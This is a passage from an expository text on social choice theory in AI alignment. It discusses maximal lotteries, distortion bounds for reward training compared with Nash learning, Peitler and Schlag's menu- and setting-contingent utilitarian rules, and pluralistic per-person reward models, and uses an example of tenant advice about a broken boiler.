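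The conditions otherwise resemble Arrow's. If everyone likes lottery $p$ at least as much as $q$, and someone strictly prefers it, so does the collective. The collective preferences among lotteries over a given menu depend only on individuals' preferences among those lotteries. The rule also treats everyone alike, which is a stronger requirement than ruling out a dictator. Given at least five alternatives and a sufficiently varied range of possible preferences, only one rule meets these conditions. It ranks $p$ above $q$ if a randomly chosen person is more likely to prefer an alternative drawn from $p$ to one drawn from $q$ than the reverse. The maximal lottery is the one with no other lottery ranked above it.

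This rule can always choose a lottery, even when preferences among lotteries form a cycle. Every menu has at least one lottery that no other beats, because mixtures are allowed and preferences change gradually as the probabilities change.

However, the theorem restricts how individuals may feel about risk. Brandl and Brandt prove that the conditions can be met only if each person compares lotteries as the collective does, by asking which is more likely to give the better result, regardless of how much better it is. Dev does not compare lotteries this way. He would give up a guaranteed reminder for a lottery between the letter and withholding rent only if the letter had at least a 90 per cent chance, whereas under the theorem's assumption 50 per cent would be enough.

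For people like Dev and Ella, who maximise expected utility, a rule can meet the conditions only if everyone sorts the alternatives into just two grades, such as acceptable and unacceptable, which makes it approval voting. The theorem therefore reconciles Arrow's conditions by excluding the strength of preference that Harsanyi and his successors wanted to count. Brandl and Brandt acknowledge this, and point to experiments in which many people compared lotteries as the theorem requires. Those experiments support the assumption as a description of some choices, but they don't settle whether a rule should ignore how strong Ella's preferences are.

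### Withdrawing a response from a circle

If developers compute the maximal lottery separately for each menu, it satisfies Arrow's IIA, because the calculation uses only the margins between available responses. But it can violate menu independence. Suppose the company bans advice to withhold rent, so the assistant must choose between the reminder and the letter for Ana, Ben and Cleo. Two of the three prefer the reminder, so the maximal lottery now gives it every time. Before the ban, the assistant sent the two responses equally often. If we rank responses by how often the assistant gives them, the ban has turned a tie into a clear order, so menu independence fails. Luce's condition fails too, because the ratio between the two probabilities has changed.

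The ban did not change the majority's preference for the reminder over the letter. Brandl and Brandt prove that choices under their rule satisfy contraction, but contraction preserves a choice only if it remains available. The even three-way split is no longer available because it includes the banned response.

Their own example shows how much the weights can still change when a proposal is withdrawn. A hundred delegates rank four budget proposals, and the rule gives A a weight of 1/6, B 1/6, C 2/3 and D nothing. Withdrawing D does not change these weights. Withdrawing A instead leaves a cycle among the other three, and under the same formula C's weight falls from 2/3 to 1/10, while B gets 4/5 and D gets 1/10.

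Banning even a response that the assistant rarely gives can have a large effect. Suppose 51 per cent of people prefer the reminder to the letter, 70 per cent prefer the letter to withholding rent, and 70 per cent prefer withholding rent to the reminder. The lottery then gives withholding rent a probability of only 2.4 per cent and splits the rest evenly between the other two. If the company bans advice to withhold rent, the letter's probability falls from 49 per cent to zero.

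A company could avoid these jumps by training once on all three responses and then filtering out the banned one. For Ana, Ben and Cleo, the reminder and the letter would then each have a probability of one half, the same ratio as before the ban. But the banned response would still influence the result. If Ben moved withholding rent from second place to last, the reminder would become the Condorcet winner and the filtered assistant would always send it, even though nobody had changed their mind about the reminder and the letter. The choice between recomputing and filtering is the same as the choice between Sen's narrow and broad Borda rules.

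Halpern and colleagues warn that adding a near-duplicate can also change the lottery, however close it is to the original. Suppose 51 per cent prefer the reminder to the letter, so the assistant always sends the reminder. Now add a reworded reminder, which 55 per cent prefer to the original but only 49 per cent prefer to the letter. Each response now beats one of the others and loses to the other, and the margin between the two reminders, 0.10, is five times each of the other margins. The lottery gives the letter 71 per cent and each reminder 14 per cent. A closer copy would have less effect here, but could still change the result if the original reminder and the letter were more evenly matched.

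### How much average utility each method can lose

The arguments for maximal lotteries so far concern majorities, but Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, judged training methods by how well they serve people on average. A method's *distortion* is the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility any policy could achieve to the average utility of the policy the method produces. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means people may get as little as half the average utility that was possible.

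They assumed that everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that each person chooses between two responses with some randomness:

$$P(\text{person } i \text{ prefers } y \text{ to } z) = \sigma\big(\eta\,(u_i(y) - u_i(z))\big).$$

The number $\eta$ measures how consistently people choose the response they like more. (The paper calls it $\beta$, but elsewhere in this discussion $\beta$ stands for the drift penalty.) If someone picks a response worth 0 over a response worth 1 only 1 per cent of the time, $\eta$ is about 4.6.

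With one comparison per person, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$D(\eta) = \frac{\eta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\eta}}{1-e^{-\eta}}$$

when there are many responses, even with unlimited data. At $\eta = 4.6$ this is about 2.34. Maximal lotteries achieve this bound exactly. The table gives approximate worst cases for large $\eta$.

| Situation | Borda-style reward training | Nash learning |
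|---|---|---|
| The policy may move any distance from the starting model | Between $\eta$ and $\eta^2/4$ | $\eta/2$ |
| The policy must stay near the starting model | Grows at least exponentially with $\eta$ | $\eta/2$ |
| As above, and developers don't draw the two responses in a pair independently | No limit | $\eta/2$ |

The proof for Nash learning uses the fact that the trained policy is chosen at least half the time against every permitted opponent, including the one with the highest average utility. The policy's average utility can still be lower than that opponent's, because choice probabilities don't exactly reflect utilities, but only by a factor of at most $D(\eta)$. A Borda winner is only known to beat the comparison pool on average. Comparing its utility with that of the best response therefore requires applying the bound twice, which gives a guarantee of $D(\eta)^2$, or about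 5.5 at $\eta = 4.6$.

The exponential bound comes from a response that annotators see often but the assistant almost never gives. To apply the construction to the boiler case, suppose 96 per cent of people value advice to withhold rent at 1, the letter at 0.22 and the reminder at 0. The other 4 per cent value the reminder at 1 and the rest at 0. Advice to withhold rent makes up 99 per cent of the comparison pool, but the starting model hardly ever gives it, and the limit on drift prevents training from changing that.

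At $\eta = 4.6$, the letter beats withholding rent in 4.6 per cent of comparisons and the reminder does so in 4.9 per cent. Since nearly all comparisons involve withholding rent, the reward model scores the reminder higher. Yet people choose the letter over the reminder 70 per cent of the time, and the letter's average utility is 0.21, against 0.04 for the reminder. Nash learning compares the two directly and favours the letter. For larger values of $\eta$, a much smaller minority is enough to reverse the order, so the loss of utility can be far greater.

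This construction needs a comparison pool very different from what the starting model produces. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly reward training can do when the two match. The results also rely on comparing the strength of different people's preferences. Using the same $\eta$ for everyone treats people who choose equally consistently as having equally strong preferences, so a naturally decisive person counts as caring more. The guarantee weakens as people become more consistent, because $\eta/2$ then grows without limit.

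High average utility can also hide poor results for some people, a gap Gölz and colleagues note in their framework. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) studies distortion for groups.

### Why labels hide strength of preference, and what would reveal it

Random choices carry some information about the strength of preferences, because people choose less consistently when they care less. Developers could recover differences in average utility by counting choices if a person's chance of choosing a response rose in direct proportion to how much more they liked it, but the logistic curve flattens as the utility gap grows. At $\eta = 4.6$, a gap of 0.01 raises the probability of choosing the better response by about 1.1 percentage points above one half. A gap of 1 is a hundred times as large but raises it by only 49 points, about 43 times as much.

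Gölz and colleagues use an example to show why no method can do better than $D(\eta)$. Suppose 2.3 per cent of people value one special response at 1 and everything else at 0, while the rest value the special response at 0 and everything else at 0.01. The strong preferences of the few and the weak preferences of the many cancel out, so every comparison splits evenly. The special response has 2.34 times the average utility of any other, but it can't be identified from the labels, even with more of the same kind.

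Halpern and colleagues point out that this affects fairness as well as averages. Suppose one response gives everyone a utility of 2, and another gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. The averages are equal, but someone who cares about the worst-off would choose the first. One comparison per person isn't enough to make that choice, because the labels don't distinguish an indifferent population from an evenly divided one.

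Asking each person for two comparisons gives developers more information. In the example with the special response, its few enthusiasts would choose it both times. If a person's two choices are independent of each other, the special response beats two different opponents about 25.6 per cent of the time, while an ordinary response beats two other ordinary ones 25 per cent of the time. Enough data would reveal this small difference if developers record which labels came from the same person. Halpern and colleagues report that in linear models, under mild conditions, two comparisons per annotator are enough to work out the whole distribution of preferences in the population. Developers could then optimise for average utility, for the worst-off or for any other standard.

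They describe a similar result for asking people to choose the best of three responses, and add that how long someone takes to answer may also indicate how strongly they feel. These results assume particular models of how people choose, so they show what is possible in principle, not how well it would work with real annotators. Best-of-three questions would also need a suitable method of analysis, because fitting the standard formula for lists can let near-duplicates split the vote.

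## 2024 to 2026: Two rules, each relaxing one of Arrow's restrictions

Arrow's theorem places two restrictions on the information an aggregation rule may use. Arrow's IIA excludes people's opinions about alternatives off the menu, and menu independence excludes information about which alternatives are on it. In a manuscript dated April 2024 and posted online in September 2026, Peitler and Schlag prove that keeping either restriction in full and relaxing the other leaves exactly one acceptable rule. Both rules add up utilities on a 0–1 scale, like relative utilitarianism, but one takes the scale from the menu and the other from the whole setting.

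This is economic theory, not a method for training reward models. It assumes the planner knows how every individual ranks every lottery over the alternatives, which comparisons between pairs of responses don't reveal.

### The conditions, strict and relaxed

A society has $n$ individuals and a finite set $A$ of alternatives. Each individual has von Neumann–Morgenstern preferences over lotteries on $A$. Only a menu $S$ of these alternatives is available in a given situation, and the rule ranks all lotteries over $S$. The ranking may depend on the menu and the preference profile. Peitler and Schlag require a rule to meet three conditions. The collective preferences on every menu must satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions and respect unanimous preferences, as in Harsanyi's theorem. Swapping two people's preferences must also leave the result unchanged.

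These are stricter versions of Arrow's requirements that a rule produce a ranking, respect unanimity and have no dictator, so no rule can meet them together with both Arrow's IIA and menu independence.

The relaxed conditions use the idea of a *comparable* alternative. An alternative $a$ is comparable relative to a set $B$ that doesn't contain it if each individual finds it exactly as good as some lottery over $B$:

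$$\text{for every individual } i \text{ there is a lottery } x_i \text{ over } B \text{ with } x_i \sim_i a.$$

$\sim_i$ means that individual $i$ is indifferent. The lottery can differ from person to person, so the definition only requires that nobody finds $a$ better than their favourite in $B$ or worse than their least favourite. In the boiler example, a letter that Dev and Ella both rate between the reminder and the original letter is comparable. Advice to break into the landlord's house is not comparable, because Ella finds it worse than everything else.

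Under relaxed menu independence, removing alternatives from the menu leaves the ranking of the rest unchanged if every removed alternative is comparable relative to those that remain. Under relaxed IIA, changing opinions about some unavailable alternatives does not affect how the menu is evaluated if those alternatives are comparable relative to all the others both before and after the change.

Peitler and Schlag cite Sen's apple example as a reason to relax menu independence, but their relaxed condition wouldn't allow the reversal in that example. If the second apple is just as good as the first, the two are comparable, so removing the second can't change the ranking of the other options.

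### The two theorems

Let $W_B$ be the relative utilitarian total when each person's utilities run from 0 to 1 over the set $B$. Anyone who is indifferent among everything in $B$ adds nothing to the total. If the setting contains at least $2n+4$ alternatives, the three basic conditions lead to the following rules:

| | Menu-contingent utilitarianism | Setting-contingent utilitarianism |
|---|---|---|
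| Condition kept in full | Arrow's IIA | Menu independence |
| Condition relaxed | Menu independence | Arrow's IIA |
| Alternatives ranked by | $W_S$, scaled over the menu | $W_A$, scaled over the setting |

Each rule is the only one that meets all of its conditions, and none of those conditions is superfluous. If the collective preferences didn't have to meet the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions, for example, Sprumont's relative egalitarianism would also qualify.

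The setting-contingent rule is Dhillon and Mertens's relative utilitarianism, but the new theorem also covers people whose preferences are identical or exactly opposed. This section's two rules agree whenever the whole setting is on the menu.

### Three people and a withdrawn option

Suppose Hana, Ivo and Jun have to choose among $x$, $y$ and $z$. Their utilities already run from 0 to 1:

| | $x$ | $y$ | $z$ |
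|---|---|---|---|
| Hana and Ivo, each | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Jun | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Total | 2 | 2.8 | 0.5 |

(The theorems need at least ten alternatives for three people. The setting could also contain seven rewordings of $y$ that everyone likes exactly as much as $y$, which wouldn't affect any of the numbers here.)

| Situation | Menu-contingent choice | Setting-contingent choice |
|---|---|---|
| All three available | $y$, by 2.8 to 2 | $y$, by 2.8 to 2 |
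| $z$ withdrawn | $x$, by 2 to 1 | $y$, by 2.8 to 2 |
| $z$ withdrawn, and Hana and Ivo now value it at 0.9 | $x$, by 2 to 1 | $x$, by 2 to 1 |

When $z$ leaves the menu, $y$ becomes the worst available alternative for Hana and Ivo. Their utility for it on the menu's scale drops from 0.9 to 0, and $x$ wins, even though neither rule would have chosen $z$ and nobody's preferences have changed. The setting-contingent rule still chooses $y$, because $z$ is still possible and comparison with it still shows that Hana and Ivo would hardly mind getting $y$.

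Now suppose Hana and Ivo come to like $z$ only as much as $y$, while $z$ remains unavailable. This doesn't affect the menu-contingent rule. But on the setting's scale, $y$ is now tied for the worst possible output for Hana and Ivo, so it falls to 0 and the setting-contingent rule switches to $x$, even though all three people still feel the same about $x$ and $y$.

With two options on the menu, the menu-contingent rule is a majority vote. Everyone who isn't indifferent gives 1 to the option they prefer and 0 to the other, so each option's total is the number of people who prefer it. Under Arrow's IIA, a rule can use only which of the two options each person prefers, because a person's preferences among lotteries over two options depend only on that. Condorcet's circle therefore returns if a group uses the menu-contingent rule on two options at a time, even though the rule always gives a proper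 ranking when all the options are on one menu.

### Why the weights must be equal

Peitler and Schlag's proof of the menu-contingent theorem starts from Harsanyi's result that the collective utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities. They then use *polar* alternatives to show that the weights are equal once everyone's utilities run from 0 to 1 over the menu. A person's polar alternative is the best on the menu for that person and the worst for everyone else, like a prize that only one person wants.

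Suppose first that the menu contains only polar alternatives, one per person, and that the collective likes Hana's prize at least as much as Ivo's. Now suppose Hana and Ivo swap preferences, so that each wants the prize the other used to want. The collective ranking of the two prizes stays the same, because it can't depend on who holds which preferences. But the new situation is the original one with the labels on the prizes exchanged. If labels make no difference, the collective must also have liked Ivo's prize at least as much as Hana's originally, so it was indifferent between them.

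None of the conditions says outright that labels make no difference. The proof establishes this with copies, starting from the situation after the swap:

1. Two unavailable alternatives serve as copies of the two prizes. Arrow's IIA lets us assume that everyone finds each copy exactly as good as its original.
2. Add the copies to the menu and remove the originals. Nobody's best or worst changes, so the same ranking now holds between the copies.
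3. The originals are now unavailable, so IIA lets us change what people think of them. Let each original become exactly as good as the *other* prize's copy.
4. Bring the originals back and remove the copies. Everyone's preferences about the prizes are what they were before the swap, and the collective ranking has turned round.

The last part of the proof takes an ordinary menu and assumes that each person has a polar alternative outside it. Hana's polar alternative is as good for her as her favourite on the menu, and as bad for Ivo and Jun as their least favourites. Adding these alternatives to the menu doesn't change anyone's scale, so it doesn't change the ranking of the original menu either. Hana's polar alternative gets 1 from her and 0 from everybody else, so its weighted total equals Hana's weight. Since the collective is indifferent among the polar alternatives, all the weights are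 equal. The unanimity condition makes them positive. The polar alternatives can then be removed, and by Arrow's IIA the result holds even if no alternative outside the menu is polar.

This argument needs alternatives outside the menu, so the total number of alternatives has to be large. Peitler and Schlag look at three alternatives at a time and trim the rest of the menu to at most $n$ alternatives that are each somebody's worst, plus one that everyone likes as much as their favourite. That makes at most $n+4$ alternatives, and the $n$ polar alternatives bring the total to $2n+4$. The theorems fail with $2n$ alternatives or fewer, because there is then a profile in which every alternative is somebody's outright best or worst. No alternative is comparable in that profile, so the relaxed conditions never apply to it, and a rule could use unequal weights there and equal weights everywhere else.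 The results don't settle the cases with $2n+1$, $2n+2$ or $2n+3$ alternatives.

The proof for the setting-contingent rule is almost the same. It treats the whole setting as the menu, and menu independence then extends the ranking to every smaller menu.

For 1,000 people, the theorems require 2,004 alternatives, which is easy if the alternatives are texts. An appendix extends both theorems to infinite settings, but only for people who have a best and a worst possible alternative, and a question about a boiler, for example, may not have a worst possible response.

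The relaxed conditions come fairly close to assuming the conclusion that utilities should be put on a 0–1 scale. They let an extra alternative matter only if somebody finds it better or worse than everything else, which is the only way it can affect such a scale. They therefore rule out equalising the variance of people's utilities, because adding a middling alternative changes the variance. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* defends that method as the fairest way to give people an equal say.

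Dhillon and Mertens, and also Brandl, used a weaker condition that restricts independence to *redundant* alternatives, for which a single lottery matches everyone's opinion. Peitler and Schlag show that, combined with their own other conditions, this weaker condition would also allow a rule with unequal weights. That rule adds 1 to each person's 0–1 utility, finds the lottery with the highest product of these sums, and uses the sums for that lottery as weights. For Hana, Ivo and Jun, the product is highest when they get $y$ for certain, and the weights are 1.9, 1.9 and 2.

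### The case for counting unavailable alternatives

The main reason to count unavailable alternatives is that they show how much people have at stake. Peitler and Schlag take their example from Pearce (2021), in *Individual and Social Welfare*. A planner must choose between $x$ and $y$ for five kindergarten children, and four of them prefer $x$. The planner then learns that these four would each have 1,001 toys with $x$ and 1,000 with $y$. The fifth child will die of an illness unless it is treated, and $y$ brings a cure while $x$ brings a slow and frightening death. Nobody's ranking has changed, but Pearce would switch to $y$ at once.

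The menu-contingent rule chooses $x$ by four votes to one. To get $y$ chosen instead, Peitler and Schlag add four unavailable alternatives to the setting. In each of them, one of the first four children dies and all the others get 1,001 toys. Suppose the fifth child also gets 1,000 toys under $y$, and that for every child the difference between 1,001 toys and 1,000 is a thousandth of the difference between 1,001 toys and dying. The setting-contingent rule then gives $x$ a total of 4 and $y$ 4.995.

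Pearce's own point is broader. He notes that IIA imposes no restriction when there are only two options, and the new information in his story is about what $x$ and $y$ would be like. In another version, the messenger reports that the first four children hardly cared and wanted to go back to playing, while the fifth expected $x$ to cause her a crisis she would probably never get over. A planner who could find this out directly would not need the four extra alternatives. The story is therefore a strong argument for taking account of how much people care, but a weaker one for measuring it by comparison with unavailable alternatives.

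Pearce also gives a general argument about a hypothetical observer who is unsure what each alternative would be like for each person. She follows the standard theory of choice under uncertainty, treats people alike, and adopts any preference they all share. After learning how everyone ranks the alternatives, she forms her own ranking. By Arrow's theorem, she can't do this for every possible profile without violating binary IIA. She must therefore be using information that binary IIA excludes, and Pearce concludes that this information is always valuable.

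The argument assumes that the observer has one ranking for all menus. If she formed a new ranking for every menu, she could satisfy Arrow's own IIA. But she seems to have little reason to do so, since she learns nothing about what $x$ and $y$ would be like for anybody when $z$ is withdrawn. For a planner who cares only about how people's lives go, the argument supports the setting-contingent side.

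Pearce has a similar reply to Arrow's example of the candidate who dies after voters fill in their ballots. The dead candidate can't win, but how voters ranked him against the survivors may still show what they think of the survivors.

He also passes on an example suggested by the economist Piotr Dworczak, the Judgement of Solomon. Two women claim the same baby, and Solomon proposes cutting it in half. The first woman would rather let the other have the baby than see it cut. The second would rather have it cut than let the first woman have it. Solomon gives the baby to the first woman, but he would have given it to the second if their feelings about cutting it had been reversed. IIA would forbid his choice between the women from depending on how they feel about that third option.

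The story shows that opinions about an option nobody intends to carry out can be informative. But the setting-contingent rule would give the baby to the wrong woman. Giving the baby to the first woman scores 1 from her and 0 from her rival, for a total of 1. Giving it to the second woman scores 1 from the second and more than 0 from the first, who prefers this to cutting the baby in half, for a total above 1. Solomon took the women's answers as evidence of who the mother was, whereas the rule treats the first woman's willingness to give up the baby as a sign that she has less to lose.

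### Missing data, extreme options and false reports

The setting-contingent rule needs information that planners rarely have, and mistakes can be harmful. To choose between $x$ and $y$ when $z$ is unavailable, the planner has to know how much Hana and Ivo value $z$. The rule chooses $y$ if they value it below 0.8 and $x$ if they value it above 0.8, so a planner who guesses wrong about $z$ could choose the wrong option.

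Extreme options cause problems even with perfect information. Ella lost most of her influence over the choice between the reminder and the letter because she found the break-in so much worse than anything else. A large setting is likely to contain something horrifying for almost everyone, and how horrifying it is will vary between people for reasons unrelated to the decision.

One remedy is to leave out dominated alternatives, those for which another alternative, or a lottery, is at least as good for everyone and better for someone. Gonczarowski and Segev (2024) report in *Quantifying Inefficiency* that Arrow called the 0–1 scale "extremely unsatisfactory" in 1951 because adding or removing dominated alternatives can change the result. They take each person's scale only from lotteries that aren't dominated, known together as the Pareto frontier. They want to measure how inefficient an outcome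 is across different situations, and they prove that their measure is the only one that meets six conditions, up to the choice of unit.

In all three situations in the table, $y$ dominates $z$, so the frontier consists of $x$, $y$ and the lotteries between them. Hana and Ivo score $x$ at 1 and $y$ at 0, Jun does the reverse, and $x$ wins by 2 to 1 every time. The result no longer depends on whether $z$ is available or on how bad Hana and Ivo think it is. But this also discards the evidence that they would hardly mind getting $y$, and the choice between $x$ and $y$ is a majority vote even when $z$ is available.

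The frontier can also depend on trivial details. When we apply this method to the children with the four extra alternatives, $y$ wins, but only because each of those alternatives gives the surviving children one more toy than $y$ does. If each alternative gave them 1,000 toys instead of 1,001, $y$ would dominate all four. The frontier would shrink to $x$, $y$ and the lotteries between them, and $x$ would win by four votes to one.

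Gonczarowski and Segev add that if each person's best and worst alternatives set the scale, an argument like theirs leads to the ordinary 0–1 sum for any number of alternatives. The requirement of $2n+4$ alternatives therefore comes from one set of conditions, and other conditions can justify the same sum without it.

People can also gain by lying about unavailable alternatives. Under Borda's rule, they can do this by ranking an unavailable alternative between two available ones. On a 0–1 scale, they can do it by understating how much they dislike an unavailable alternative. If $z$ is unavailable and everyone reports honestly, the setting-contingent rule chooses $y$. Hana and Ivo prefer $x$, and they can get it by claiming that they like $z$ as much as $y$, with no risk of getting $z$.

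When two options are on the menu, each person has the most influence if they claim that no other option is better than the one they prefer or worse than the one they don't. If everyone did this, the setting-contingent rule would give the same result as the menu-contingent rule, which is a majority vote. The extra information would help only if people reported it honestly.

People can still gain by lying when the scale is restricted to the menu. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* notes that any method of rescaling utilities is vulnerable to such lies if it respects unanimous preferences and has no dictator. If $z$ is available, Hana and Ivo can make the menu-contingent rule choose $x$ by claiming that $y$ is as bad as $z$. That lie is riskier, however, because understating $y$'s value could help $z$ win.

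### Prices for students and adults

Peitler and Schlag apply the setting-contingent rule to a company that is the only seller of a product bought by students and adults. Making the product costs nothing. At a price of $p$ dollars, students buy $2000 - 50p$ units and adults buy $7000 - 100p$. The company charges students \$20 and adults \$35 if the law allows separate prices, and charges everyone \$30 if the law requires a single price.

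Economists usually measure how well buyers do by their *consumer surplus*, the most they were willing to pay minus what they paid.

| | Separate prices | Single price | Price of zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students' surplus | \$10,000 | \$2,500 | \$40,000 |
| Adults' surplus | \$61,250 | \$80,000 | \$245,000 |
| Total surplus | \$71,250 | \$82,500 | \$285,000 |
| Each student's utility on the 0–1 scale | 0.25 | 0.06 | 1 |
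| Each adult's utility on the 0–1 scale | 0.25 | 0.33 | 1 |

Total surplus is higher with a single price, so the standard measure ranks banning separate prices above allowing them. For the 0–1 scale, the setting is all pairs of prices from the cost of production upwards. A person's best case, scored 1, is getting the product free, and the worst, scored 0, is a price so high that they buy none. If there are as many students as adults, the setting-contingent rule ranks allowing separate prices higher, because a ban would lower each student's score by about 0.19 and raise each adult's by only about 0.08. The rule ranks the ban higher if fewer than about 29 per cent of the buyers are students.

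The ban is worth \$18,750 to adults and costs students \$7,500. If adults paid students some amount in between, everyone would be better off with the ban, and the setting-contingent rule would favour it too. Governments don't usually arrange such payments, and Peitler and Schlag see the lower weight on adults' dollars as a way of allowing for this.

The menu-contingent rule would settle the same decision by majority vote, since the only options are to allow separate prices or ban them. If 40 per cent of the buyers are students, the menu-contingent rule selects the ban, while the setting-contingent rule selects separate prices.

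Peitler and Schlag say that this setting has natural bounds, but they consider only prices, and a government could also hand out money. Suppose it could give everyone the product free, plus an equal cash grant, with \$100,000 going to each of two equally large groups. The best case for students would then be worth \$140,000 in total, and the best case for adults \$345,000. Under a ban, each student would lose 0.0536 on the new scale and each adult would gain 0.0543, so the setting-contingent rule would now favour the ban. The possibility of the grants would change the recommendation, even if nobody proposed them.

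### When each rule fits

Peitler and Schlag recommend the setting-contingent rule for policymaking, because policymakers should take a broad view and often face a series of yes-or-no decisions that ought to be consistent. They recommend the menu-contingent rule for bargaining, where a fair compromise depends on what is achievable. They also suggest it when nobody knows what people think of alternatives outside the menu, or when the setting has no natural bounds. They advise planners to use only these two rules, so that nobody can tailor the context to each case.

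The advice about policymaking is sound as far as it goes. Arrow already expected societies to face the same kind of choice repeatedly, sometimes with an alternative missing. Suppose a town votes on three projects, one after another, with these effects on Hana, Ivo and Jun:

| Project | Hana | Ivo | Jun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic | +1 | +1 | −3 |
| Road | +1 | −3 | +1 |
| School | −3 | +1 | +1 |

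Each vote offers two options, so the menu-contingent rule follows the majority and approves each project by two to one. All three people end up at −1, worse off than if the town had built nothing. The rule satisfies unanimity on every menu but not over the whole series of decisions.

The setting-contingent rule avoids this. The setting contains the eight possible combinations of projects, and everyone's utility ranges from −3 to +2. Each project would lower the total by 0.2, so the rule rejects all three. More generally, every change it approves raises the same total, so a series of approved changes can't leave everyone worse off. Under the menu-contingent rule, the town would also build nothing if it put all eight combinations on one menu, but real decisions rarely come up all at once.

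In *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, Gustafsson found a similar fault in methods for acting when you are unsure which moral theory is right. Several of them, including Borda's rule and variance normalisation, can recommend a series of choices that is worse than the opposite choices according to every theory you find at all plausible.

The setting-contingent rule stays consistent only while the setting stays the same. If somebody thinks of a new possibility between the votes on the clinic and the road, people's weights may change, in which case the two decisions no longer maximize the same total. Policies last for years, so this will happen often.

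The advice about bargaining is less convincing. Peitler and Schlag define the menu as every agreement that leaves nobody worse off than having no deal, and they say fairness means ignoring agreements someone would reject. This is reasonable because nobody should be put at a disadvantage for hating a deal that was never going to happen. But the rule doesn't ensure that each person gets a fair share. Suppose two people are dividing \$100 and each values money in proportion to the amount. Every division has a total of 1, so the rule is indifferent between an equal split and giving one person everything.

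When the two people value money differently, the rule does pick a division, but a rather unequal one. In Peitler and Schlag's example, one person's utility is proportional to their share, and the other's utility for a share $a$ is $a^{2/5}$, so extra money matters less to them the more they have. The menu-contingent rule gives the first person about 78 per cent. John Nash's solution, the best known for such problems, maximises the product of the two people's gains and gives the first person about 71 per cent. Another standard solution, by Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky, gives both people the same utility on the 0–1 scale, so the first person gets about 65 per cent.

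Peitler and Schlag reject both standard solutions because they conflict with the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions. The solutions require equal treatment of two people in the same position, so they can rank a coin toss above giving either person everything. A planner who meets the conditions can never prefer a coin toss to both of its possible results. The conflict is real, but someone who turned to bargaining theory for fair shares seems to have more reason to give up the conditions than the fair shares.

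Many decisions involve both policymaking and bargaining. A company deciding what its assistant should tell tenants is setting a policy it will apply thousands of times and looking for a compromise between people who disagree. The advice then supports both rules, which can give different answers.

The menu-contingent rule is convenient when information is missing, but its results are least trustworthy on short menus. With two options, it does not account for how strongly people feel, no matter how much they have to lose. If the planner in the kindergarten knew only the children's rankings of $x$ and $y$, using this rule would mean choosing $x$ and letting the fifth child die.

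## 2024 to 2026: Where training and deployment set the menu

Both of Peitler and Schlag's rules start from each person's own utilities, which a pooled reward model doesn't keep. Some newer systems learn a separate reward for each person or group and combine them afterwards. To do this, they have to put the rewards on a common scale or turn them into rankings, and the result can depend on which responses they use for that step. Often these are the responses that the language model happened to write.

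### One reward model per person

Training a full reward model for every person would take far more comparisons than most people will supply. *Low-rank* methods assume that people's tastes differ along only a few dimensions. Everyone shares a small number $K$ of scoring functions $V_1, \dots, V_K$, and each person $n$ has their own list of $K$ weights:

$$r_n(y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{n,k}\,V_k(y).$$

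Developers fit the functions and the weights together with the Bradley–Terry model, using comparisons labeled by who made them. To add a person, they estimate only $K$ numbers. Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, cites evidence that ten comparisons can be enough.

Freedman's system uses these reward models as a jury. A language model writes a varied list of candidate responses, each juror's reward model ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner. When society's values change, developers collect a few comparisons from new people and add those people to the jury without retraining the shared functions.

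Voting avoids the problem of a common scale, because multiplying all of a juror's weights by ten leaves their ranking unchanged, but it also discards strength of preference. The jurors rank only the candidates on the current list, so once their reward models are fixed, the vote satisfies Arrow's IIA, but not menu independence. Freedman's main voting rule is instant runoff, which repeatedly eliminates the response with the fewest first places. Among the seven people with views on the boiler, the letter has three first places, and the reminder and withholding rent have two each. If withholding rent is eliminated first, the reminder beats the letter by four to three. If the reminder is eliminated first, the letter beats withholding rent by five to two. Freedman's version considers both possibilities, so the reminder and the letter tie. If the company bans advice to withhold rent before the vote,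 the reminder wins outright.

Opinions about responses that aren't on the list still matter indirectly, because each juror's weights come from comparisons of those responses. If Ana had judged them differently, her reward model might also rank the reminder and the letter differently. Arrow's IIA allows this, because it restricts how a rule combines preferences, not how developers estimate them.

Freedman tested the system on simulated people from the sixteenth, twentieth and twenty-first centuries, with moral weights that she specified by hand. Juries of 30 voted on responses to three questions, about gender equality, marriage and witchcraft. In seven of nine cases, the response that juries from a single century chose most often was the same under all four voting rules. For juries drawn from all three centuries, this was true of only one of the three questions. On marriage, the mixed juries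 most often chose one response under plurality and instant runoff, and another under Borda's and Copeland's rules. The choice of rule therefore seems to matter more when jurors disagree more, although three questions and invented jurors are weak evidence.

The Habermas Machine, which drafts statements that a group might agree on, works in a similar way. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) describes it as a simulated election. A personalised reward model uses each member's written opinion to predict how much they would agree with each candidate statement. The system turns these predictions into rankings and combines them, for example by the Schulze method, which always picks a Condorcet winner if there is one. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) objects that this method readily overrides a minority to satisfy a slight majority. It also questions whether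 the few statements that the machine samples are enough to find common ground. This second problem comes from the menu rather than the voting rule, since a statement that everybody would accept can't win if the model never writes it.

### Adding up group rewards

Other systems combine the rewards directly. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) describes earlier work by Zhong and colleagues, who learn a reward for each party and then maximise the sum of the rewards (utilitarian welfare), the minimum (egalitarian welfare) or the product (Nash welfare). Doubling one party's rewards can change the best choice under the sum or the minimum, so developers have to decide how to scale each party's rewards first.

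*APPA* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2026) takes its reward scale from the task. The groups are countries or demographic groups, and the language model has to predict how each would answer survey questions. A group's reward measures how close the prediction is to that group's answers, as estimated by a second model. The reward runs from 0 to 1, and a given prediction earns the same reward whatever other predictions are on the menu.

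To combine the rewards, they start from a family of rules proposed by Park and colleagues in 2024:

$$\mathrm{Agg}_\alpha(r_1,\dots,r_N) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\log\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{g=1}^{N} e^{\alpha r_g}\Big).$$

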